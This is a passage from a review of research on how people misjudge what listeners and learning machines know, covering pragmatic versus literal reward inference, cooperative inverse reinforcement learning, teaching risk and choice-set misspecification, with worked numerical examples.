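A dog might have smelled the ball, so Farrar and Ostojić changed the story in the next two experiments. When they combined the results of all three experiments, participants' own knowledge influenced their predictions for every kind of character, and social distance made no reliable difference.

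These results can be reconciled if closeness mainly affects how carefully people check that a message was understood. The evidence for an effect of closeness is strongest where people exchange messages, while Farrar and Ostojić's participants only predicted what a character would do. Their result with the dog also casts doubt on the idea that people stop using themselves as a starting point whenever the other mind is very different. Knowing that a machine isn't human may therefore not stop people from making egocentric errors about it. A chatbot that talks like a friend could plausibly make these errors worse, but showing this would take experiments with machine partners.

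### Leaving repair to the listener

A speaker who overestimates how well a listener has understood isn't necessarily careless, because an ambiguous message can be sensible if the listener can work out what it means or ask. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue from information theory that any efficient communication system will be ambiguous, provided that context helps to reveal what people mean. Stating what is already clear from context takes effort and adds no information.

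The psychologist Victor Ferreira made the related argument in 2008 that conversation is a division of labor. Speakers use the words that come to them easily, and listeners use context to choose among the possible meanings. On this view, speakers would waste effort guarding against every misreading in advance, because listeners will ask about the few that matter.

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* compared exchanges in many languages in which a listener signaled a problem. A listener can respond with an open request such as "Huh?", ask about a particular part ("Who?") or offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("You mean Anna?"). Across the languages studied, the more specific the response, the larger the listener's share of the total repair effort.

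Speakers sometimes make their descriptions clearer when a scene could confuse their partner, as an earlier experiment cited in *Reference frame selection in dialog* found. In that paper's own experiment, however, some groups used phrases that depended on whose viewpoint they took and never cleared up the difference. The researchers could not tell whether these participants had missed the ambiguity or were not motivated to deal with it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also cite research that tracks people's responses from moment to moment and finds that adults quickly use what they know about a partner's beliefs, particularly in live conversation.

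The division of labor works only if listeners recognize when they have not understood. The Chinese listeners thought they had understood almost twice as often as they had, so they would have asked about only a fraction of their mistakes. Ordinary listeners may do better, because they usually have helpful context that these listeners lacked. When the listener is a machine, a speaker can reasonably rely on repair only if the machine can detect a doubtful interpretation and ask about it instead of acting on its first guess.

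### Which remedies work

Researchers have had mixed success in reducing egocentric errors. In a 2003 study using the director task, having participants hide the object themselves made no difference. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (Wang, Ciranova and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in the same study, neither swapping roles with the director during practice nor giving the director a false belief about the hidden object helped.

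Wang, Ciranova and colleagues had much more success with a worked example. Sixty-eight participants played the game on a computer, and the experimenter told all of them that the director could not ask for anything she couldn't see. One group was then told only to consider the director's perspective when she asked for something like "the short torch". The other group heard the full reasoning, which was that they might be tempted to pick the shortest torch, but the director couldn't see it, so she must mean the middle one.

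The group without the full example chose the hidden object in 55.8% of critical trials, compared with 5.5% in the group that heard it.

A second experiment, with 100 new participants, separated the example's warning that the shortest torch might tempt them but couldn't be the one the director meant from its explanation of which torch she must mean. The error rate was 38% with neither part, 21% with only the warning, 13% with only the explanation, and 9% with both. The explanation reduced errors reliably, but the warning's effect was not statistically significant. Participants apparently knew that the director saw less than they did, but didn't work out what that implied about her words.

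The improvement may not carry over to other situations. Every critical instruction in the test had the same form as the example, with a word for size or position and an object to move, so participants may have learned only how to play this game. Wang and colleagues doubt that the example merely clarified the rules, because participants who heard it in the first experiment still made errors 9% of the time after their first correct answer.

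Findings also conflict on whether it helps to think about the other person. In some studies of the director task, participants made fewer errors when they followed a simple rule, such as ignoring every slot with a gray background, than when they tried to take the director's perspective. *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules* (Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues, 2020) found the reverse with a different task. Participants judged what color a disc would look through a blue filter. When they could not see the filtered disc, their answers shifted toward its true color, which they knew. The shift disappeared when the researchers asked them to imagine how the disc looked to another person.

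Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, cite earlier studies in which neither explicit warnings about the bias nor instructions to focus on the other person's perspective reduced it. Rewards and penalties also failed to reduce it in a study of accounting decisions, although a prize seemed to help students who estimated how many people could tell Coke from Pepsi.

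Four experiments by Tullis and Feder suggest why warnings might fail, although none of them tested warnings. In the first, 131 students went through a list of 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered the questions, learned the correct answers and estimated how many people could answer each question without studying it. Their own scores rose from 43% to 88%, while their average estimate for other people rose only from 53% to 57%. The correct figure was 44%. The students also became slightly worse at telling which questions other people would find hard.

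In the fourth experiment, students who relied less on their own knowledge still had this second problem. The 352 students studied some of the answers up to three times and others not at all. Half then answered each question just before estimating how many others would know the answer, and half gave all their estimates before answering anything. The second group relied less on their own knowledge, and studying the answers inflated their estimates somewhat less, but they were no better than the first group at telling hard questions from easy ones. Tullis and Feder conclude that people who set their own experience aside often have nothing better to replace it with.

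In some studies, people's predictions improved once they had information about the particular person whose knowledge they were judging. So someone giving instructions to an AI system would probably gain more from seeing what the system has in its memory than from a reminder not to assume too much.

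## 2016 to 2022: machines learn to read people as teachers

Dragan pointed out that people who know a robot is trying to learn from them stop acting as they would alone and start to teach. Early reward inference methods ignored this and treated every demonstration as an attempt to do the task well. From 2016, researchers began to design systems that interpret people's behavior as teaching. These systems can infer more from each action or sentence, but they also depend more on the person knowing what the system knows.

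### A game in which only one player knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described reward inference as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, set by the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function, and the person knows those probabilities. At each step both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did.

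The game corrects two flaws that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that copied the reward function of someone making coffee would want coffee for itself. In the game, the robot always aims to get the person what the person wants. The second is that the ordinary method leaves no room for teaching, because it assumes that the demonstrator is doing the task as well as possible. Making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out where the spare coffee is and let the robot try, even if its first cup was undrinkable.

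A small example about office supplies shows why efficient demonstrations can be a mistake. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so an efficient demonstrator makes two staples. The robot concludes that the person prefers staples, possibly by a lot, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes afterward.

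The range of θ in which teaching increases the total reward can be calculated exactly. Making one of each gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples gives 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 and, by symmetry, 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An efficient demonstrator would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from efficient demonstrations, because the shared reward gives them a reason to.

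Simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid supported the same conclusion. A simulated demonstrator that only maximized its own reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator that took the robot's learning method into account visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward when it learned from the second demonstrator.

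The ideal strategies in this game assume the person and the robot can agree on a plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. The game also rules out the mistakes that psychologists had found in speakers, because the person knows the robot's starting probabilities and sees everything it sees, so they can always work out what it has learned.

### Showing and doing

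While this theory was taking shape, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, tested how people teach by demonstration. They started from the idea that a good example rules out the alternatives. The numbers 2, 18 and 202 teach "even numbers" better than 2, 2 and 2, which might only mean "the number 2". For demonstrations, this becomes

P(demonstration | reward function) ∝ P(learner infers that reward function | demonstration)^α

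where α measures how strongly the teacher favors the most informative demonstration. The learner inside this formula is a literal one. The teacher imagines someone who treats the demonstration as ordinary behavior, and picks the demonstration that would lead that person to the right answer.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves, and they knew the partner had not learned where the goal was. To reach a goal in the upper right, a person could go up first or right first. Going right first would also suit a goal in the lower right, so it is less informative. Out of three chances for each goal, people showing a partner the goal took the more informative route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

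The second experiment used a grid with colored tiles. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants knew which colors were safe. Those doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those showing it walked across several safe colors and stayed on colored tiles when plain white ones were available. They also went back and forth between safe tiles, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for participants doing the task.

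Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not assume that the demonstrators were teaching. It recovered the reward function more accurately from people who were trying to teach than from people who were only doing the task. Teaching can therefore help even a learner that is not designed to expect it.

Participants were told that someone else would have to learn from their behavior, so the experiments did not test whether people can judge for themselves what a learner knows. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later wrote that communicating through demonstration depends on a shared understanding between the two people, because without it a pause or a repetition has no special meaning.

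### The case for pragmatic learners

If people teach, a learner that treats their actions as ordinary behavior wastes information. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) argued that robots should use people's natural skill at cooperation. In their version of the game, the person is noisily rational, meaning more likely to choose an action the more it advances the task or usefully changes the robot's beliefs. The robot uses this model of the person to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Since each player's best behavior depends on the other's, the method looks for a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other, which avoids an endless chain of reasoning about the other player's reasoning.

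They illustrated this with a simulated kitchen. A person wants soup, but the robot starts out expecting salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A literal learner cannot correct its initial mistake. A pragmatic learner, seeing the same behavior, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it infers that the person wants soup and helps make the right meal.

With four possible recipes, the calculated success rates were as follows.

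| How reliably the person chooses well (β) | Literal robot, person not teaching | Pragmatic robot, person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very unreliable) | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

In these tests, which involved no real people, a fairly error-prone teacher with a pragmatic robot did about as well as a perfect cook with a literal robot. The table's two columns differ in both the robot and the person, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the pragmatic reading alone.

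Computing these strategies was slow, even for small kitchens. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster method, which made larger problems solvable. In the solutions, the person again taught, and the robot got better results for them by interpreting their actions as teaching.

Proponents of pragmatic learners therefore have a reasonable case. People already teach and interpret each other in this way, and a machine that did the same could learn from fewer actions and recover from a wrong first guess. Fisac and colleagues acknowledged the practical difficulty that more than one convention can work. If a robot takes a blue button to mean "fetch the red object", a person who knows this should press blue to get red. The person and the robot need to settle on the same convention, and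 people usually settle on the obvious one.

The model also assumes that the person can calculate the robot's beliefs or infer them from its behavior, and it treats any errors as random noise. But speakers in the psychology experiments erred mostly toward overconfidence, and averaging over random noise does not correct that bias.

### A missing allergy

In an invented example, an assistant that orders meals has to work out whether someone needs to avoid nuts, and both answers are equally likely at the start. The person writes, "Order me a curry." People without an allergy leave nuts unmentioned 95% of the time, and otherwise bring them up for some other reason, such as wanting extra cashews. People with an allergy leave nuts unmentioned 10% of the time if they think the assistant knows nothing about them, and 80% of the time if they think it already knows about the allergy.

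Now imagine 100 people with an allergy and 100 without. If they all think the assistant is ignorant, it receives 10 short requests from people with an allergy and 95 from people without. A pragmatic learner that assumes people think this way puts the probability of an allergy at

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) = 0.10 / 1.05 = 9.5%

If they all think the assistant already knows, it receives 80 short requests from people with an allergy and 95 from people without. The right probability is then

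0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) = 0.80 / 1.75 = 45.7%

A literal learner draws nothing from the omission and stays at 50% in both cases.

When people think the assistant is ignorant, the pragmatic learner is right and the literal learner ignores good evidence. The literal learner would have to ask everyone about nuts or needlessly leave them out of many meals. When people think the assistant already knows, the pragmatic learner's estimate is 36 percentage points too low, while the literal learner's is only four points too high. The four-word request is the same in both cases, so the assistant cannot tell from it which case applies. Models from 2024 and 2025 address this by including the person's beliefs about the machine.

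Fisac and colleagues describe literal inference as assuming that the person acts as if the robot already knew the goal. Someone who wrongly believes the machine knows what they want will act in roughly that way, which is why the literal learner came close.

### Which mistake is safer?

Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse to treat a teacher as someone who isn't teaching or to treat someone who isn't teaching as a teacher. Their proof covers any game in which the person and the learner share a payoff, such as the accuracy of the learner's estimate. Write U(person, learner) for that payoff. The proof needs two people and two learners:

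- H₀ is a person who is not trying to teach.
- R₀ is the literal learner, which gets the highest payoff that any learner could get with H₀.
- H₁ is a person who teaches, and who gets at least as high a payoff with R₀ as H₀ does.
- R₁ is the pragmatic learner, which gets the highest payoff that any learner could get with H₁.

The teacher does not have to be perfect. Any way of behaving counts as teaching if it does at least as well with the literal learner as ordinary behavior would. The four combinations then fall into this order:

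U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality takes one step to prove.

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best learner for a teacher.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because teaching, by definition, does not lower the payoff with the literal learner.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best learner for someone who is not teaching.

Of the two mismatched pairs, a teacher with a literal learner ranks second, and a person who isn't teaching with a pragmatic learner ranks last. A designer who cannot tell whether people will teach therefore risks less by building a literal learner. The pragmatic learner is still the better choice if people are certain to teach, and to do it as the model expects.

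*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building task that can be used to quantify the ranking. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two left to place. The person places one, and then the robot places the other. A "wide" shape needs both blocks at the side, and a "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape and the robot knows this.

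A person who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching is equally likely to place either block first. When a literal learner sees a block go to the side, its probability for the wide shape therefore rises only from 20% to 33%. It still guesses the tall shape and puts the last block on top, so nobody can get the wide one. A pragmatic learner reasons that a teacher who wanted the tall shape would have started with the top block to avoid confusion, so it takes a block at the side as a clear request for the wide shape. The shares of people who get the shape they want are as follows.

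| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Person who teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Person who does not teach | 80% | 60% |

The 60% comes from people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side, as half of them do. The pragmatic robot treats that choice as a deliberate signal and builds the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer the task as a partial answer to Milli and Dragan. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the result, however accurate its model of them is. The task supports this, since everyone who wants the wide shape can get it from the pragmatic robot and nobody can get it from the literal one. But people can use that control only if they know which actions the robot treats as signals. If they don't, a more responsive robot is also more likely to respond to something they didn't mean.

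### A test with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from the colored-tile experiment, for which Ho and colleagues had recruited 60 participants. Each learner watched a demonstration and picked the most probable of the eight reward functions.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, even with people who were teaching, the literal learner was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one, although the difference could be due to chance. The pragmatic learner did better when a computer generated demonstrations that followed the model of a teacher exactly, so the problem was that real teachers differed from that model.

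One difference was that some of the people asked to teach taught little. For only 70% of them, the model of a teacher fitted better than the model of someone just doing the task. In a simulation where 30% of the teachers behaved as if they were just doing the task, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. A model in which people switch between teaching and doing from one step to the next fitted the data best if they taught about half the time. The best-fitting proportion varied a lot from person to person, and including that variation also lowered the pragmatic learner's accuracy to 90%.

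This cannot be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan concluded that people must also have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal learner coped better with those. The result comes from one small experiment in a very simple world, so it may not hold for other tasks, but it shows that a pragmatic learner can lose its advantage even when people are trying to help it.

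### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to fix the pragmatic learner with a more accurate model of people, the one in which people switch between teaching and doing. This model predicted the demonstrations much better, but the learner's estimates of the reward function did not improve.

A model could get better at predicting what people do without getting better at inferring what they want, because Bayes' rule uses only the differences between how people with different preferences behave. If everyone walks at the same speed whatever they want, for example, predicting walking speed more accurately doesn't help with inference. A model could also improve on many such details while getting worse at predicting the one action that distinguishes two preferences.

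Milli and Dragan proved that this can happen with a data set of nine observations, three from people with preference A and six from people with preference B. Each person takes one of three actions. Two models make the same predictions for people with preference A but different predictions for people with preference B.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with A, observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
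| People with A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| People with B, observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| People with B, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| People with B, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the observed behavior exactly, and it makes the nine observations four times as probable as the second model does. But only action 2 matters for inference, because action 1 always means A and action 3 always means B. If the learner starts with even odds, then after action 2 the first model gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each, while the second gives A 1/3 and B 2/3.

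Action 2 occurs three times in the data, once from a person with A and twice from people with B. The probability that each model assigns to the right answers, called its inferential likelihood, is therefore

first model: (1/2)³ = 1/8 ≈ 0.125

second model: (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

In Milli and Dragan's paper, the model that predicts behavior less well is better at inferring preferences. The paper prints the second value with an exponent of 3 instead of 2, which does not fit its own data. An exponent of 3 would give 0.099 and reverse the result.

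The example works because two errors cancel. Preference B is twice as common as A in the data, but the learner starts with even odds, and the second model's mistake about behavior happens to offset this. With the correct starting odds, the first model would be better at inference too. The proof therefore shows that a model can be better at prediction but worse at inference, but it doesn't show that this happened in the tile experiment. Milli and Dragan say only that it may help explain the result.

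### Learning from what people say

The tile experiment used demonstrations, but most people instruct AI systems in words. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues tested pragmatic learning from language in *How to talk so AI will learn*. Participants acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms, whose value depended on color and texture. The guide could see one patch of three mushrooms, which some tourists would visit before going on alone to one or three more patches, while others would visit only that patch. For each tourist, the guide chose either an instruction, such as "take the spotted green mushroom", or a description, such as "spots are worth +1".

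Whether an instruction or a description is better depends on how long the tourist will be alone. An instruction leads the tourist to the best mushroom in the patch the guide can see but helps little in a patch without that mushroom, while a description is useful in other patches too. The 99 participants whose data the researchers kept seemed to understand this, and mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the rest.

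The researchers then gave all 2,772 messages to several learners and calculated how well each would do on average in future patches. Always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75.

| Learner | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the guide has one patch in mind | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the actual number | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number from the message | 0.94 |

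Unlike in the tile experiment, every pragmatic learner beat the literal one. The best one allowed for different possibilities about how far ahead the guide was thinking. It took an instruction as a sign that the guide was thinking only of the present patch and a description as a sign of longer plans, and it generalized accordingly. The researchers had used results on the same data to choose the value of one parameter, which represents how reliably guides pick the best message. That probably made little difference, because this learner scored at least 0.85 at all ten values they tried.

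Almost all of the gain came from instructions. Interpreting them pragmatically raised the average reward by 0.42, while interpreting descriptions pragmatically lowered it by 0.07. The literal learner could use an instruction only when the named mushroom was available and otherwise picked at random, which left a lot of room for improvement. A pragmatic learner could infer that the guide preferred that mushroom to the other two in the patch, and use that preference elsewhere. With the tiles, the literal learner already drew conclusions about preferences from every step, which may be why reading more into the demonstrations added so little.

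The small loss on descriptions probably came from the model's wrong assumption that guides would exaggerate when this would help the tourist, for instance by claiming that spots worth +1 were worth +2. Participants nearly always told the truth, so the pragmatic learner gave true statements too little weight.

### Teaching a learner that doesn't exist

Participants in the mushroom experiment also had little reason to misjudge the learner, because the researchers explained how tourists would respond to each type of message and the guides chose from menus. The experiment therefore supports pragmatic learning for people who have been told how the learner works, but most users of AI systems have not been told.

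The payoff ranking has the same limit. Its second step assumes that teaching does not lower the payoff with the person's actual literal learner. That assumption may fail when the person wrongly believes the learner is better informed. Suppose a person with a nut allergy usually orders the same nut-free curry. If they ordered it without trying to teach, a literal learner would get some evidence from the choice. Because they think the assistant knows about the allergy, they write "surprise me" instead, and the learner gets no evidence.

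The other two steps show which learner is best for a real teacher and which is best for someone who isn't teaching, but this person is neither. The theorem therefore does not rank the two learners for people who are wrong about what the machine knows.

In the allergy example, either learner can do better. If all 200 people think the assistant already knows about any allergy, it receives 175 short requests, 80 of them from people with an allergy. The pragmatic learner puts the chance of an allergy at 9.5%, so it includes nuts in every meal and gets 95 orders right. The literal learner puts the chance at 50%, so it guesses at random and gets about 88 right. If the payoff is the number of correct orders, the pragmatic learner does slightly better.

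If serving nuts to someone with an allergy is five times as bad as leaving them out needlessly, the pragmatic learner still includes nuts, because it assigns such a low probability to an allergy. Its 80 mistakes are as bad as 400 needless omissions. The literal learner leaves nuts out of every meal, but does so needlessly only 95 times.

Mismatched knowledge may also harm some forms of teaching more than others. *Show or Tell?* reports a cooperative game in which the teacher and the learner did not always perceive the same things. The mismatch affected teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions. If the same holds when people teach machines, a mistake about what the machine can perceive would harm a typed request more than a demonstration.

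## 2018 to 2022: how wrong assumptions distort the inferred preferences

### A learner that cannot see what matters

Demonstrations can also mislead a learner that cannot perceive what the person cares about. For example, a driver may slow down near a school because children are around, but the car learning from that driver has only distance sensors and simple cameras. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) worked out how much harm this can do.

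In Haug and colleagues' model, the reward of a situation is a weighted sum of its features, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The learner perceives only some of the features, or only certain combinations of them. They define the teaching risk as the length of the part of the weights that the learner cannot perceive. The risk ranges from 0, if the learner perceives everything that affects the reward, to 1, if it perceives nothing that does.

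If the learner copies the person's behavior perfectly as far as it can see, then

gap in true reward ≤ teaching risk × difference between the two behaviors

The difference is in how often each feature occurs in the two behaviors, including features the learner cannot see. If the learner copies imperfectly, the bound has a second term that grows with the copying error.

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At each step, the learner moves one cell to the left or right. If it can perceive only whether it is in the middle cell, which is worth nothing, the teaching risk is 1. Now suppose that it can also perceive the rightmost cell. The squares of the five values add up to 2.5, and the rightmost cell contributes 1 of that, or 40%. The risk therefore falls to

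√(1 − 0.4) = √0.6 ≈ 0.77

The best behavior is to go right and then alternate between the two rightmost cells, which earns 0.75 per step on average. But a learner that perceives only the middle cell cannot tell this from its mirror image, alternating between the two leftmost cells, which loses 0.75 per step. A teacher could instead alternate between the middle cell and the one to its right. That earns only 0.25 per step, but its mirror image also loses only 0.25. This second demonstration is therefore safer but no better on average, because a learner equally likely to copy the behavior or its mirror image would average zero after either demonstration.

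The teacher in this model knows exactly what the learner perceives, so the result does not cover the harder case of a person who misjudges a limited learner. Someone who wrongly believes that the learner perceives all five cells will give the optimal demonstration, having no reason to do otherwise, and this leads to the worse of the two possible outcomes.

The same difficulty affects the remedy Haug and colleagues propose, in which the teacher makes more features visible, for instance by adding a sensor to a car. Their algorithm always adds the feature that lowers the teaching risk most, and in simulations it consistently did better than adding features at random. But a teacher who wrongly thought the learner could already perceive both end cells would choose a cell next to the middle, and the true risk would fall only from 1 to 0.95.

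The bound is often too pessimistic. In simulations with 100 features, many learners with a fairly high teaching risk still did well, especially when later rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones. A learner could then do well by finding any good spot, even a distant one.

A learner may also fail to notice that it is missing something. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that a robot should check how well its hypotheses explain a person's correction, and learn less from the correction if none explains it well. This reduced unintended learning in tests, and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extended the approach to demonstrations. The approach works when the person does something that the robot's hypotheses explain poorly, but a request that leaves out a detail usually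 looks normal, so it would give the robot no reason for caution.

### Errors about what a learner knows and how fast it learns

People can misjudge both what a learner already knows and how quickly it learns. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) compared these two mistakes in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*. They directly studied false beliefs about a learner, but reversed the usual roles by having a computer program choose examples to teach a simulated human student to tell moths from butterflies. The student was learning to classify images, not to infer preferences.

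The student gives every possible rule a score and multiplies that score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the rule. The program uses its model of the student to look for the smallest set of examples that should bring the student's error down to a target.

Mistakes about what the student knows at the start do limited harm. If the program's estimates of the starting scores are at most 20% too high or too low, the student's final error is at most 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times the target. This guarantee doesn't extend to mistakes about the learning rate. Devidze and colleagues proved that, for any given size of mistake, the student's final error is at least 50% in some tasks.

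Suppose, for example, that η is 0.5 and the program must cut a wrong rule's score to a thousandth of its starting value. That takes ten examples that contradict the rule. If the program uses a value of 0.9 for η, it stops after three examples, when the score is still an eighth of its starting value. If it uses 0.1, it gives 66 examples, most of them unnecessary. In the experiments, stopping at the wrong time seemed to be the main cause of failure, and Devidze and colleagues suggest deciding when to stop by checking the student's actual progress.

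By analogy, a user stops teaching too early if they correct an assistant once and assume it has learned the preference. The equivalent remedy would be to check what the assistant has learned.

The reassuring result about prior knowledge also doesn't cover a teacher who is certain that the learner has ruled out a wrong idea when it hasn't. Such a teacher gives that idea a score of zero, so the bound on the harm divides by zero and guarantees nothing. A user who is wrongly sure that an assistant remembers their allergy is in much the same position, so the theorem does not show that this mistake is harmless.

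### Options the person never had

Milli and Dragan studied learners that were wrong about whether people were teaching. A learner can also be wrong about which options people were choosing among, known as their choice set. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shelf also holds a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

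False beliefs about a machine can shrink a choice set in the same way. Someone who doesn't know that an assistant can compare train fares won't ask it to. A learner that assumes they considered asking may infer that they don't care about the price. The research on choice sets applies here only by analogy, because it varied what people could do or demonstrate, not what they believed about the learner.

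The mistake enters through the denominator of the noisy-rationality formula:

P(choice | reward function) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / (sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options the learner thinks the person had)

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry a cup of coffee. The arm is so hard to control that even this person's best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. As a numerical example, suppose the learner starts with even odds on whether the person wants to keep the coffee in the cup or spill it. The reward is the share of coffee kept in the first case and the share spilled in the second, and β is 5. After the person spills 75%, the learner's conclusion depends on which outcomes it assumes they could have achieved.

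| Options the learner thinks the person had | Probability that the person wants to keep the coffee in the cup |
|---|---|
| Spilling 75% or 100% (correct) | 78% |
| Spilling 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 8% |
| Spilling 75% only | 50% |

Jonnavittula and Losey proved that a learner can become certain of the wrong reward function if it overestimates the person's options, but at worst learns nothing if it underestimates them.

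The proof assumes that people always pick the best option they have. If the learner imagines a better option that the person did not have, the true reward function cannot explain the choice. The learner then gives it zero probability and can end up favoring a wrong reward function that fits. If the learner thinks the person had only one option, every reward function explains the choice equally well, so the learner's beliefs stay the same.

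Jonnavittula and Losey therefore recommend assuming too few options. A robot can't wait for people to demonstrate all their options, because people trying to do a task well rarely choose the worst ones. Even someone with two options and a β of 5 has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one even once in 50 demonstrations. The algorithm instead compares each demonstration with variations the person could almost certainly have produced, for example by making small slips or giving fewer joystick commands.

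Ten students tested the method by teaching a robot arm three tasks with a joystick that could not produce the movement they wanted. The method estimated the intended reward function more accurately than a standard one that assumes people can demonstrate anything, and the students preferred it. But the researchers had built the limitations into the controls, so the test favored a method designed for them.

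Freedman and colleagues gave the opposite advice, to lean toward assuming too many options. They simulated people demonstrating routes across small grids containing lava, and measured regret, the reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Negative regret means the wrong assumption helped.

| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
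|---|---|---|
| Left out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Did both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added options the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Did both | No | 2.06 |

The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 cancel out because swapping the real set and the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain when the person would make the same choice from either set. If both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is zero, although individual cases can still produce a loss.

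The largest regret arose when a person had only poor options and the robot assumed better ones were available. In one example, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the robot considered was shorter and crossed less lava. The chosen route therefore looked like the worst available, and the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes with plenty of lava.

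The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Freedman and colleagues had two reasons for assuming many options. Extra options helped slightly when the person had the best option. A larger set is also less likely to leave out options the person had while adding better ones they lacked, the combination that caused the most regret. But adding better options that the person lacked caused some regret even when the robot left nothing out. Jonnavittula and Losey wanted to avoid that error because the people they studied could not demonstrate what they wanted. Someone who underestimates an assistant resembles those people, because the most useful request never occurs to them. Assuming fewer options therefore seems to suit this person better, as long as the learner doesn't also assume options they lacked.

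The papers also differ on how assuming too many options affects a learner's confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that it makes the learner overconfident, while in simulations by Freedman and colleagues it tended to make the robot underconfident. The proof applies to people who never make errors. Once a learner allows for errors, it can become overconfident or underconfident. In the coffee example, adding only the 50% spill to the correct options lowers the probability from 78% to 50%, so the learner becomes less sure. Adding the 0% and 25% spills as well lowers it to 8%, which makes the learner confident and wrong.

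### When it would be better not to infer anything

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with planning biases such as short-sightedness and optimism. These biases are systematic errors, as people's misjudgments of machines often are. But they are not beliefs about the system that is learning, so the findings apply to those misjudgments only by analogy.

A rational planner values a situation by considering each possible action and taking the best:

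value = highest expected value of (immediate reward + γ × value of the next situation)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts. Chan and colleagues created biased planners by changing one part of this equation at a time. Lowering γ makes a planner short-sighted, and inflating the chances of good outcomes makes it optimistic. They then tested how well a robot could infer the reward function from each planner's behavior.

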